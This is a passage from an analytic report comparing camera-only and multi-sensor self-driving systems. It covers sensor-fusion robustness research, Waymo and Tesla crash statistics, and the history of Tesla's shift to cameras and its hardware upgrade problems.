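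A second, separate system might have prevented the crash. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber told investigators that the two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and that the brake controller had no way to choose between commands from the two systems. This problem is very similar to Musk's question about which sensor to follow when they disagree. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

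The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone.

### When a sensor fails or gives bad data

A combined system should keep working if it loses a sensor. Narayanan and colleagues tested this by removing each sensor completely from their 2026 detector, which they had trained with occasional missing inputs. The detector kept 85.2% of its mean average precision (mAP) without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

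These figures understate the importance of cameras, because nuScenes tests only whether a detector can find ten kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, and not whether the car can read a traffic light. A car that had lost all its cameras might avoid most obstacles while pulling over, but it could not keep driving normally through a city.

Losing lidar lowers scores more on this benchmark because they depend heavily on accurate distances. On the broader nuScenes score, the combined detector gets about 62 out of 100 without lidar. The camera-only StreamPETR scored 67.6, though on a different set of test drives and with a different image network. A combined detector that has lost its lidar may therefore be worse than a good camera-only detector. A developer could avoid this by keeping a separate camera network ready to take over.

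Bad data, such as images taken through snow on a lens, can do more damage than missing data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested detectors with dirty camera lenses and with no camera images at all, and all of them did worse with the dirty lenses.

The last row of the table of artificial faults is some of the best evidence for Musk's claim. When the lidar lost part of its view, BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, scored 27 out of 100, although its cameras were fully working. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, scored 42 on the same drives. BEVFusion had learned to depend on lidar, so with a faulty lidar it did worse than a detector without one.

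However, this happened because of how the network combined the sensors. Narayanan and colleagues' detector, which was trained with missing inputs and learned to adjust how much weight it gives each sensor, scored 46 with the same fault, slightly more than BEVFormer. It scored 75 with both sensors working.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) shows a similar difference in simulated driving. In low light, the camera part of TransFuser, which combines cameras and lidar, mistook a gravel shoulder for road, and the car left the road on a bend. A model that gave less weight to unreliable sensors completed the same route. The researchers chose this single example, so it shows that such a design can help but not how often.

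Musk is therefore right that an extra sensor can reduce safety. This can happen if the car waits for every sensor to agree, brakes for every false echo, or if its network relies on a faulty sensor. But developers can avoid or reduce each of these problems, so they don't support his general claim that lidar and radar reduce safety. Removing radar may well have been an improvement for Tesla in 2021, when its radar was coarse and its software could not combine radar and camera data well. That is weak evidence against a system designed from the start to use imaging radar and lidar.

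### Deliberate interference

Independent failures happen by chance, but an attacker can choose which sensor to disturb. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well five systems that combine cameras and radar withstand such attacks. Two of the systems detect objects and three estimate distances. The researchers blurred or distorted the camera images in recorded drives, or altered the radar data, but never both at once.

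Strong blur in the camera images reduced the mAP of both object detectors by about a quarter. The average error of one of the distance systems rose from about 2 m to 7 m with the mildest blur of one type, and to 10 m with the strongest. The radar data stayed correct but did not prevent these errors.

Disturbing the radar had little effect. When the researchers removed 70% of the radar points, both object detectors lost less than 3% of their mAP. A system that relies so little on radar also gets little help from it when the camera fails. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, the software may discard the radar points from that car.

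These systems therefore have two sensors but little redundancy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same distinction as Mobileye between sensors that merely overlap and systems that can each work alone. Imaging radar might also improve the results, because the radars in the nuScenes cars return few points.

The rule for combining sensors also determines what an attacker can achieve by disturbing only one. If the car brakes when either of two sensors detects something, a false reading from one is enough to make it brake. If it brakes only when both do, hiding an obstacle from one is enough to prevent braking. With three separate sensors and a rule that any two must agree, the attacker has to disturb at least two.

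## What crash records and official tests show

Simulations and individual crashes show how a second sensor can help or do harm, but measuring how safely a whole fleet drives requires its crash rate per mile. Waymo publishes enough data to calculate that rate. Tesla publishes less, and by October 2026 its cars had driven only about a sixtieth as many miles as Waymo's with no one at the wheel.

Crash rates also measure the whole service, not just its sensors. A fair test of sensors would need two fleets, one with lidar and radar and one without, on the same streets and with equally good software. Nobody appears to have run such a test.

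### Waymo and human drivers

The best independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Its main difficulty was that robotaxi companies report a larger share of their crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, even a scrape while turning into a car park. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, including a third of those that injure someone, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

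Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of their crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. The companies had reported 977 separate incidents, but the researchers removed about a quarter of them, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no real crash. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

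They then compared those 64 crashes with about 900,000 police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same four urban areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human driver. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
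| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Chance alone could put the true overall reduction anywhere from about 60% to 75%.

The Austin result is very weak evidence because it rests on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 1.9 crashes, and Waymo cars would have about 0.7 if they crashed at the same rate as in the other cities. Two crashes nearly matches the human figure, but cars with the lower rate would also have two or more about 15% of the time.

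The overall figure could also mislead because Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often. If human drivers had split their miles between the four cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84 instead of 4.06, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower.

Other differences are harder to correct for. The San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can do better than average and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymos also drive many miles empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the rate for human drivers, but nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside.

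Insurers want more evidence before they charge different rates for automated miles. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that an insurance trade association is asking for claims data on crash frequency, causes and repair costs.

The study contains only a few clues about sensors. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, 91% less often than human drivers. Lidar and radar measure the distance to the car in front very well, but constant attention to the road would also prevent most such crashes. The Waymo was stopped in 28 of the 64 crashes. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main cause in only 10, or one every 5 million miles. Better sensors could have prevented few of the other 54, although a car that detects trouble early can sometimes avoid another driver's mistake.

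About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by time of day, so the higher share may only mean that Waymos did more of their driving at night. Only two of the crashes happened on wet roads. The study therefore can't show whether lidar helps at night or radar helps in rain, where their supporters expect them to help most.

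### Waymo's figures for serious crashes

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers in the cities where it operates. To allow for unreported crashes, its researchers have added an estimate of them to the human total. They have also looked separately at crashes that people nearly always report, such as those that set off an airbag.

Waymo reports each result as both a percentage and a number of crashes avoided, so readers can estimate the crash counts. The results cover about 170 million driverless miles, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*.

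| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 277 | 47 | 83% |
| Any injury | 663 | 119 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 67 | 5 | 92% |
| Cyclist injured | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 31 | 6 | 81% |

By September Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The change from 92% means little, because the earlier figure came from three crashes where 38 were expected. One crash more or fewer would move it by nearly 3 points, and three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 77% to 98%. Even a 77% reduction would be a very large improvement on human driving.

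Waymo has an interest in these results, but they agree well with the independent study. Waymo's method gives injury crash rates of about 0.7 per million miles for its cars and 3.9 for human drivers, while the IIHS study gives 0.28 and 1.49. Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high, mainly because Waymo counts many minor injuries that the IIHS researchers judged too slight to report, and adds unreported human crashes. The reduction is almost the same, 82% by Waymo's method and 81% in the IIHS study. Differences in definition distort a comparison little if they affect both sides equally, but most published figures on Tesla use a different definition for each side, which distorts the comparison badly.

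### Three kinds of Tesla mile

Tesla's mileage figures mix three kinds of driving, and only one resembles Waymo's.

| Kind of mile | Who can prevent a crash | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with an employee on board | The employee | About 2.1 million paid miles by July 2026 |
| Driverless robotaxi | Nobody on board | More than 3.3 million by October 2026 |
| Customer's car on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | The driver | More than 10 billion |

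Electrek reports about 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles by the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 380,000 were driverless, which leaves about 2.1 million that were not.

Tesla's driverless mileage is growing fast. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports from the company's quarterly results that the total was just under 2 million miles at the end of September. By about 21 October it had passed 3.3 million, an increase of roughly 1.3 million miles in three weeks. Texas had authorized 811 driverless Teslas by then, so each would have needed to cover nearly 80 miles a day, which is plausible for a taxi.

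On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this includes supervised driving. If it does, no more than about 8 million miles can be driverless. Kothari cites a tracking website that puts the fleet at more than 1,300 cars. The Texas register listed 1,958 two days later, but it includes every car with permission to operate, even those not yet carrying passengers.

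The 10 billion customer miles are the least useful evidence for judging a driverless car, although Tesla makes its boldest safety claim about them. Tesla reports one major crash every 5.3 million miles on Full Self-Driving, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Particle News' *teslas fsd supervised fleet tops 10 billion miles hitting musks data target* reports that researchers dispute the comparison, because the two figures are based on different ways of counting crashes and customers use the system more on highways, which are safer.

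The highway effect is real but fairly small. Suppose people have 0.5 major crashes per million miles on highways and 2 in cities, and do 35% of their driving on highways. Their overall rate is then about 1.5. Now suppose they use a system that is exactly as safe as they are on each kind of road, but 58% of its driving is on highways, which is about Tesla's latest share. Its rate will be about 1.1, which makes it look 23% safer. This can't explain an eightfold difference. But a customer's car also has a driver who is supposed to stay alert and correct its mistakes, so the result measures the system and the driver together.

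Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes reported in July 2026 with Tesla driver assistance in use, four of them fatal. At about 29 million miles a day, that is roughly one report per 4 million miles.

### Crash reports from Tesla's robotaxis

On Tesla's July results call, Ashok Elluswamy said the driverless cars had "zero notable incidents" in their first 380,000 miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, he added that the only reports were of other vehicles hitting a stationary Tesla.

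In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a more recent newsletter article, Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's records from July 2025 to September 2026. Nineteen happened with a safety monitor on board and 24 without. One of those 24 sent someone to hospital.

A remote employee was steering the car in five of the 43 crashes. Three of those five happened after Tesla began removing its monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself, which shows that the software sometimes needed human help. These crashes provide little evidence about the software's perception at the moment of impact, because a person was driving through a video link.

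Twenty-four crashes in nearly 2 million miles is about 12 per million. Waymo's own record shows why this rate can't validly be compared with the human rate in the IIHS study, which is a third as high.

| Drivers | What the figure counts | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Crashes reported to police | 4.06 |
| Waymo, driverless | Every crash reported to NHTSA on public roads | 7.4 |
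| Waymo, driverless | Only those a person would probably report to police | 1.28 |
| Tesla, driverless | Every crash reported to NHTSA | About 12 |

When IIHS researchers applied the same standard to Waymo's crash reports and police reports of crashes by human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was less than a third of the human rate. In a comparison of the raw reports, Waymo's rate would have appeared almost twice as high as the human rate.

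Nobody seems to have done the same for Tesla. Among all the companies in the IIHS study, 22% of reports were for crashes serious enough to report to the police. If Tesla's share were the same, it would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles. Its true share is probably higher, because NHTSA's rules have excluded many minor scrapes since June 2025. If it were half, the rate would be 6 per million miles. The human rate falls between these two estimates, so the reports are not enough to support Motorhead's headline.

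The reports suggest that Tesla's driverless cars crash more often than Waymo's did. Tesla has more reports per mile even though the newer rules require fewer reports. But the difference isn't large enough to be sure of. Tesla's 24 may include crashes in car parks, which the IIHS researchers removed from Waymo's total. Waymo's rate would have been closer to 10 if they had left those crashes in.

Tesla's driverless cars had roughly 20 crash reports per million miles up to July and roughly 10 in August and September, although with so few crashes the drop could be luck. Motorhead also argues that Tesla's record is getting worse, citing a rise in driverless crashes from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster than crashes.

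Crash totals can easily mislead, as the new Cybercab's record shows. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers eight crashes from the car's first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of them happened in driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less, and both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

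### What 3.3 million miles can show

In 3.3 million miles, a fleet with the human rate in the IIHS study would have about 13 crashes of the kind people report to the police, and a fleet with Waymo's rate would have about 4. The first fleet would have eight or fewer only about 8% of the time, and the second would have nine or more only about 3% of the time, so Tesla has driven far enough for a rough answer about ordinary crashes. However, there is no count of Tesla's crashes that uses the same definition. Three researchers could probably produce one from a few dozen crash descriptions if Tesla left enough detail in them.

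Tesla's October total of 3.3 million miles is far too small to show whether its fleet has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, the expected number over 3.3 million miles is 0.07. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 93% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would have a nearly 50% chance. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or 40 times Tesla's October total, to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

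Tesla's driverless miles so far also include little late-night driving, one of the conditions that matter most for cameras. The service began running around the clock in all eight of its areas only on 12 November 2026, and all 24 driverless crashes in Motorhead's count happened before then. The next few months of reports should be a better test of cameras in the dark, provided someone separates the night miles from the rest.

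### The federal driver-assistance test

In May 2026 Tesla's Model Y became the first car to pass the driver-assistance tests that NHTSA had added to its new-car ratings. The four tests cover emergency braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, blind-spot warning, and blind-spot intervention, in which the car itself acts to avoid a vehicle alongside.

The pedestrian test is the most relevant to the choice of sensors, because it includes runs in darkness and the Model Y has no lidar or radar facing the road. The result is good evidence that cameras can detect a person at night and measure the distance well enough to brake at town speeds. It also weakens any claim that a car needs lidar for basic emergency braking.

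The tests are pass or fail, so the Model Y's result can't show whether a car with radar would have stopped sooner. Being first to pass doesn't mean other cars failed, since some manufacturers may not have had a car tested yet. The dummies also appear in planned positions on a clear track, without fog, low sun or a muddy lens.

The standard is also far below what a driverless car needs. A car that passed 100 runs out of 100 would show only that it fails fewer than about 3 times in 100. A system that reliable is very useful as a backup that a human driver rarely needs, but a driverless car would depend on it all day, every time it met a pedestrian.

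### What differs besides the sensors

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would not show how much of the difference came from lidar and radar, because the two services also differ in almost every other way.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Detailed map of each area before service starts | Much less reliance on detailed maps |
| Remote staff | Advise the car | Can also drive it |
| Operating domain | 15 US cities | Eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida |
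| Software | Separate perception and planning parts, trained together | One end-to-end network |
| Published mileage | Driverless miles by city and year | Occasional totals |

Where and in what conditions a car drives can by itself change the result a great deal. Waymo used the same kinds of sensor in Phoenix and San Francisco, but it beat human drivers by 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. Some of that gap comes from the human figures, since police in Arizona record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, while police in California start at $1,000. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that Tesla's early service areas were often on the outskirts of cities. Driving there is usually easier than in central San Francisco.

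The record of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, shows that having several kinds of sensor does not guarantee results like Waymo's. Cruise's cars also had lidar, radar and cameras, and they drove many of the same San Francisco streets as Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it published too little about its mileage. But they judged Cruise's car to be the main cause, or possibly the main cause, of 22% of its more serious driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company soon stopped driverless service.

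### Not seeing and misjudging

Individual failures are sometimes more informative about sensors than crash rates are, because one can ask whether the car missed something or detected it and responded wrongly. Waymo's recalls, which are mostly software updates, are useful first examples.

Two of Waymo's software recalls followed crashes in which more sensor measurements would have added little. The first came in February 2024, after two of its cars, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path, although the sensors had detected it. The other recall came in June 2024, after an empty Waymo hit a wooden telephone pole in an alley at 8 mph. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", so it treated hitting the pole as less serious than it was.

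It is less clear what went wrong in the crashes behind the May 2025 recall. Waymos hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed 16 times between 2022 and 2024. Thin objects are hard for every sensor to detect. Lidar beams a tenth of a degree apart are 3.5 cm apart at 20 m, so a chain 1 cm thick can largely fall between them. In an image from the example camera in earlier sections, the same chain is one pixel thick. Software can still combine these traces over several frames as the car gets closer, so the fault was probably partly in the sensing and partly in the software.

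In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. A school bus is one of the easiest objects on the road to detect. Waymo's cars have the cameras needed to read its lights, and they must then obey the rule to stop.

In October 2026 NHTSA was looking into allegations that Tesla's robotaxis ignore the lower speed limits near schools. The lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so the car has to read a sign, work out whether it applies and slow down. Lidar would not help with any of that, but a detailed map listing every school zone and its hours probably would.

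Some hazards can't be detected by any of these sensors. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked SUV and that the car, travelling at about 17 mph, braked as soon as the child began to appear. Even if it brakes instantly at 7 m/s², a car at that speed needs about 4 m to stop. Cameras and lidar can't see through an SUV, so the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly, which is a matter of judgement.

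The four Cybercab crashes in driverless service are harder to classify. From 5 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 0.4 m, so long-range detection was not the problem. The car may have failed to detect something very close to it or misjudged a gap, or another driver may have hit it.

The clearest cases of a car failing to see are the nine crashes in glare, fog and dust that NHTSA is investigating, which happened in customers' Teslas with a driver at the wheel. Most of the driverless failures described here were errors of judgement. Elluswamy would expect this if sensors were no longer the main problem. Dolgov would also expect it of Waymo's cars if lidar and radar had already prevented most of the failures to see.

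## How Tesla's choice of cameras became hard to reverse

If failures to detect things turn out to limit Tesla's driverless cars, the company could still add lidar or radar. In early 2016 that would have been a fairly small change, because every new Tesla already had a forward radar and the company had not yet sold a self-driving package. Now Tesla would also have to deal with the millions of cars already on the road, its promises to their owners, and a robotaxi designed around cameras. This is lock-in, in which past choices make it hard to change course even if another option is now better.

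### How Tesla adopted radar and dropped it

Tesla began fitting its cars with radar in October 2014 to support a single forward camera. In September 2016, Tesla let radar trigger braking by itself, and *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), published by the company, called radar a "primary control sensor".

A drinks can whose hollow base faces the car can return as strong a radar echo as a large obstacle. To keep the car from braking for a can, Tesla's engineers extracted six times as many objects from the same radar and compared snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart to tell which echoes came from real obstacles. They planned to start with gentle braking and use full force only when the software put the probability of a collision at about 99.99%. They also hoped to bounce the signal under the car in front to detect obstacles hidden from the camera by that car.

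Nearly all of this was software, so the company could later undo it with an update. Tesla would lose the engineers' work, but no customer would have to bring in a car.

Tesla's next commitment, in October 2016, was much harder to undo. Tesla (2016) announced that all its new cars would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a level of safety well above a human driver's. The hardware was eight cameras, a forward radar, a new computer and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which time echoes of sound to measure distances of a few metres. Tesla praised the radar for providing data on "a redundant wavelength" that gets through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo makes much the same argument today. Fortune (2016) pointed out that leaving out lidar could keep costs down in the short term, but lidar would probably get cheaper.

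When Tesla announced the plan, it could have added a sensor for little more than the price of the part. With each car it sold afterwards, it had more to lose by admitting that the hardware was not enough.

Sensors are hard to add to a car after it is built. Musk said retrofitting Tesla's older cars would not be possible, according to WNYC's *Tesla Has Begun Making All Its New Cars Self-Driving* (2016). He later explained that it would mean stripping down the entire car and replacing more than 300 parts.

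Tesla stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in May 2021. In a notice quoted by Electrek, the company warned that automatic steering would work only up to 75 mph and with a longer following distance. Tesla also temporarily switched off the features that drive an empty car across a car park to its owner and steer a drifting car back into its lane. Motor Authority reports that the Model S and Model X lost their radar in February 2022, while cars for other markets kept it longer.

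The Washington Post reported in 2023, citing former employees, that some Tesla engineers had objected to removing radar. They warned Musk that cars could crash if something obscured the cameras, but he overruled them, according to the report. The newspaper also reported that crashes and near misses rose after the radar was removed. This is weak evidence against the removal, because Tesla was giving its Full Self-Driving software to many more drivers in the same period.

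Tesla's cars without radar quickly regained their official ratings. NHTSA withdrew its check marks for features such as automatic emergency braking but had restored them by October 2022. Consumer Reports and IIHS also reinstated their endorsements of the Model 3 after further tests. Cameras could evidently handle basic driver assistance, although they were not ready when Tesla removed the radar.

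In October 2022 Tesla announced that it would remove the ultrasonic sensors too. It withdrew four features from the affected cars: parking distance warnings, automatic parking and two versions of Summon, which moves the car with nobody inside. Electrek reported that the distance warnings returned just under six months later, now based on cameras. The other features did not return until 2024. Notebookcheck cites a teardown which found that removing the sensors saved about $114 a car, which would be $228 million a year on 2 million cars.

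In 2023 Tesla put a new forward radar, with a listed range of 300 m, in the Model S and Model X. A filing with the US communications regulator suggested that it probably wasn't the high-resolution imaging radar observers had expected. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software did not use radar even in cars that had it. Having a radar already in the car would make it cheaper for Tesla to reverse its choice of cameras alone, but the Model 3 and Model Y, which make up most of its sales, have none.

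A carmaker can stop using a sensor much more easily than it can add one. When Tesla gave up radar, it could leave the old units in place and ignore them, but to add radar to all its cars, it would have to open up every one. A developer that starts with several kinds of sensor can therefore change its mind more easily than one that starts with cameras alone.

### Computers that could not keep up

Tesla has already had to deal with cars whose hardware fell short, although the main problem was the computer.

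| Hardware | First sold | Forward radar | Upgrade for driverless operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 | Yes | None |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2016 | Yes | Free Hardware 3 computer for owners who had bought the self-driving package |
| 3 | 2019 | Until 2021 or 2022 | Discount on a new car, or a new computer and cameras |
| 4 | 2023 | Model S and Model X only | Tesla says none is needed |

By 2018 Tesla had trained networks that were too large for the computers in its cars, so it designed its own chip for Hardware 3. The new circuit board was the same size as the one in Hardware 2.5, so mechanics could swap them. Owners who had bought the self-driving package got the new computer free. Tesla set the price for subscribers at $1,500 and cut it to $1,000 within days. In 2022 a judge in Washington State ordered a free upgrade for one owner because Tesla had said since 2016 that its cars had the necessary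 hardware. The ruling was a default judgment, so it is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

Hardware 3 then fell behind as well. Tesla installed it in about 4 million cars, and Teslarati reports that some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for the self-driving package. Musk first admitted in January 2025 that this hardware was insufficient, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. In April 2026 he said these cars "simply do not have the capability" to drive unsupervised, because Hardware 3 has only an eighth of the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4 (Electrek, 2026).

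Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read data from its memory chips. A large network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, don't fit on the processor, so the processor must keep reading them from memory. Suppose it runs the network 36 times a second and reads every parameter once per run. At 224 GB a second, the published figure for a Hardware 4 chip, the network can have about 6.2 billion parameters of one byte each. At an eighth of that bandwidth, it can have about 780 million.

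At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that the designers had intended Hardware 3 to have about a third of Hardware 4's bandwidth. He blamed the shortfall on a part of the chip that another company had designed, as IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) reports. In 2019 Tesla had advertised 68 GB a second for each Hardware 3 chip. An eighth of Hardware 4's 224 GB a second is 28 GB a second, about 40% of the advertised figure.

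Lidar would not have solved this problem. The cameras in these cars are also inadequate, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). They have 1.2 megapixels, and newer ones have 5. With the same field of view, a 5-megapixel camera captures a pedestrian 100 m away in as many pixels as the older one does at about 50 m.

Tesla has offered owners who bought the package either a new computer and a full set of cameras, which it would install in "micro factories" in large cities, or a discount on a newer car. It has published no price or timetable. A question about free upgrades ranked fifth among those shareholders submitted for the October 2026 results call. Tesla skipped it and answered some that ranked lower, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026)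 reports that in December Musk again raised the possibility of a discount.

Meanwhile, owners have received a cut-down version of the newer software. Some then reported that their computers overheated, with circuit boards above 90°C, and a few said theirs had failed completely. 快科技's *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑！大量车主报过热罢工 有人直接烧坏* (2026) notes that the same fault code existed years earlier and that Tesla has not confirmed a link.

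The bill depends mostly on how many owners Tesla compensates. Suppose the owners of 500,000 of the 4 million cars bought the package, and a new computer and cameras cost $3,000 per car to install. Upgrading only those cars would cost $1.5 billion, and upgrading all 4 million would cost $12 billion. Refunding the 500,000 buyers $8,000 to $15,000 each would cost $4 billion to $7.5 billion.

The law may limit what Tesla has to pay. Ehsan's *Tesla Just Won in Court* (2026) reports that a US federal appeals court ruled in October that people who bought self-driving from Tesla could not sue as a class, so each must decide whether a separate case is worth the trouble. In Austria, two law firms are preparing a suit for hundreds of owners, according to trend's *Tesla droht Klage in Österreich* (2026).

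Tesla now says that Hardware 4 is good enough for unsupervised driving. Electrek (2026) is sceptical, because Tesla said the same about Hardware 3 and is already planning a version of Hardware 4 with twice the memory. The Cybercab also uses a modified version of Hardware 4 that customers' cars don't have. But Tesla's Model Y robotaxis already drive without anyone at the wheel, which no car with Hardware 3 ever did in public service, so the claim about Hardware 4 has much better support than the earlier one.

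### A car without a steering wheel

The production Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began building it in April 2026 and started using it to carry paying passengers in Austin in September. The company has said it aims to build at least 2 million a year.

If the software falls short, Tesla can still sell a Model Y to someone who will drive it, but a Cybercab that can't drive itself safely has to stay parked. If Tesla found that its cameras were not good enough at night or in heavy rain, it would lose the income from those hours on every Cybercab it had built.

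Leaving out the steering wheel commits Tesla to driverless operation, but not necessarily to cameras alone. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel either, and it uses lidar and radar. Tesla could add sensors to later Cybercabs, and those in its own fleet already return to depots where mechanics could work on them. By 10 October, Tesla had registered only 319 Cybercabs in Texas. For now, changing the sensors would be far cheaper for the Cybercab than for the cars Tesla has sold to customers, but the cost will rise quickly if production does.

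### Why an early lead can last

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how this kind of commitment can build up. He considered technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a pattern economists call increasing returns.

In his simplest example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every 10 people who adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every 10 adopters. After n adoptions, their values are

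A = 10 + 0.1n and B = 4 + 0.3n

The first user chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. This makes A slightly better for the second user, while B stays at 4 because nobody has used it. Everyone therefore chooses A, which is worth 20 after 100 adoptions. If everyone had chosen B instead, B would be worth 34.

Changing course also becomes steadily harder. A payment of just over 6 would have persuaded the first user to choose B. After 50 adoptions of A, the payment would have to be more than 11, and after 100 adoptions, more than 16.

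Cameras were the obvious choice for Tesla in 2016 because it could afford to put them in every car. Tesla then used video from those cars to improve its software, and better software helped sell more cars, but none of this growth benefited lidar.

Arthur's users each consider only their own benefit, whereas a company can accept a loss now for a gain later. Suppose Tesla had made 50 adoptions of A and then switched to B. B would be worse than A for the next 55 adoptions, and Tesla would need about 110 adoptions of B to make up the total loss. The switch might well be worth it, but only if Tesla could be confident that B would keep improving three times as fast as A. If both improved at the same rate, B would never catch up.

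Tesla would not have to start from nothing, either. Other developers have been adopting B, in Arthur's terms, and have spent years improving lidar and the software that combines it with cameras. Tesla could buy the sensors, read the research and hire people who have done the work.

### What holds Tesla to cameras

Tesla's promises to owners are probably the biggest obstacle to reversing its choice of cameras. If Tesla put lidar in its robotaxis and said that driverless cars needed it, it would be admitting that every car it had sold since 2016 lacked necessary hardware. Owners' lawyers would certainly quote the announcement. Marc Pollefeys, the ETH Zurich researcher, told IEEE Spectrum in 2021 that Tesla was "stuck in that story" and had to keep people's hopes alive because so many had already paid for the package.

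Musk's public statements make the choice harder to reverse. He has said that lidar and radar make cars less safe, so adding either would contradict him as well as the company. The harm this would do to Tesla is hard to estimate. Tesla went from praising radar's "redundant wavelength" to removing radar within five years, and sales did not suffer noticeably. But that change saved money and gave existing owners no grounds for a claim, neither of which would be true of adding sensors.

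Tesla's training data is less of an obstacle to adding lidar than it may appear. By mid-2021 Tesla had trained its vision system on more than 1.5 petabytes of video. None of that video would teach a network to combine cameras with lidar, which requires simultaneous recordings from both sensors. Still, if Tesla put lidar in 10,000 new cars and their owners each drove 30 miles a day, it would collect about 110 million miles of combined data in a year, more than half of Waymo's total driverless mileage. Collecting data on rare events would take longer. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 11 times in that year, whereas Tesla's customers encounter one about three times a day while using Full Self-Driving.

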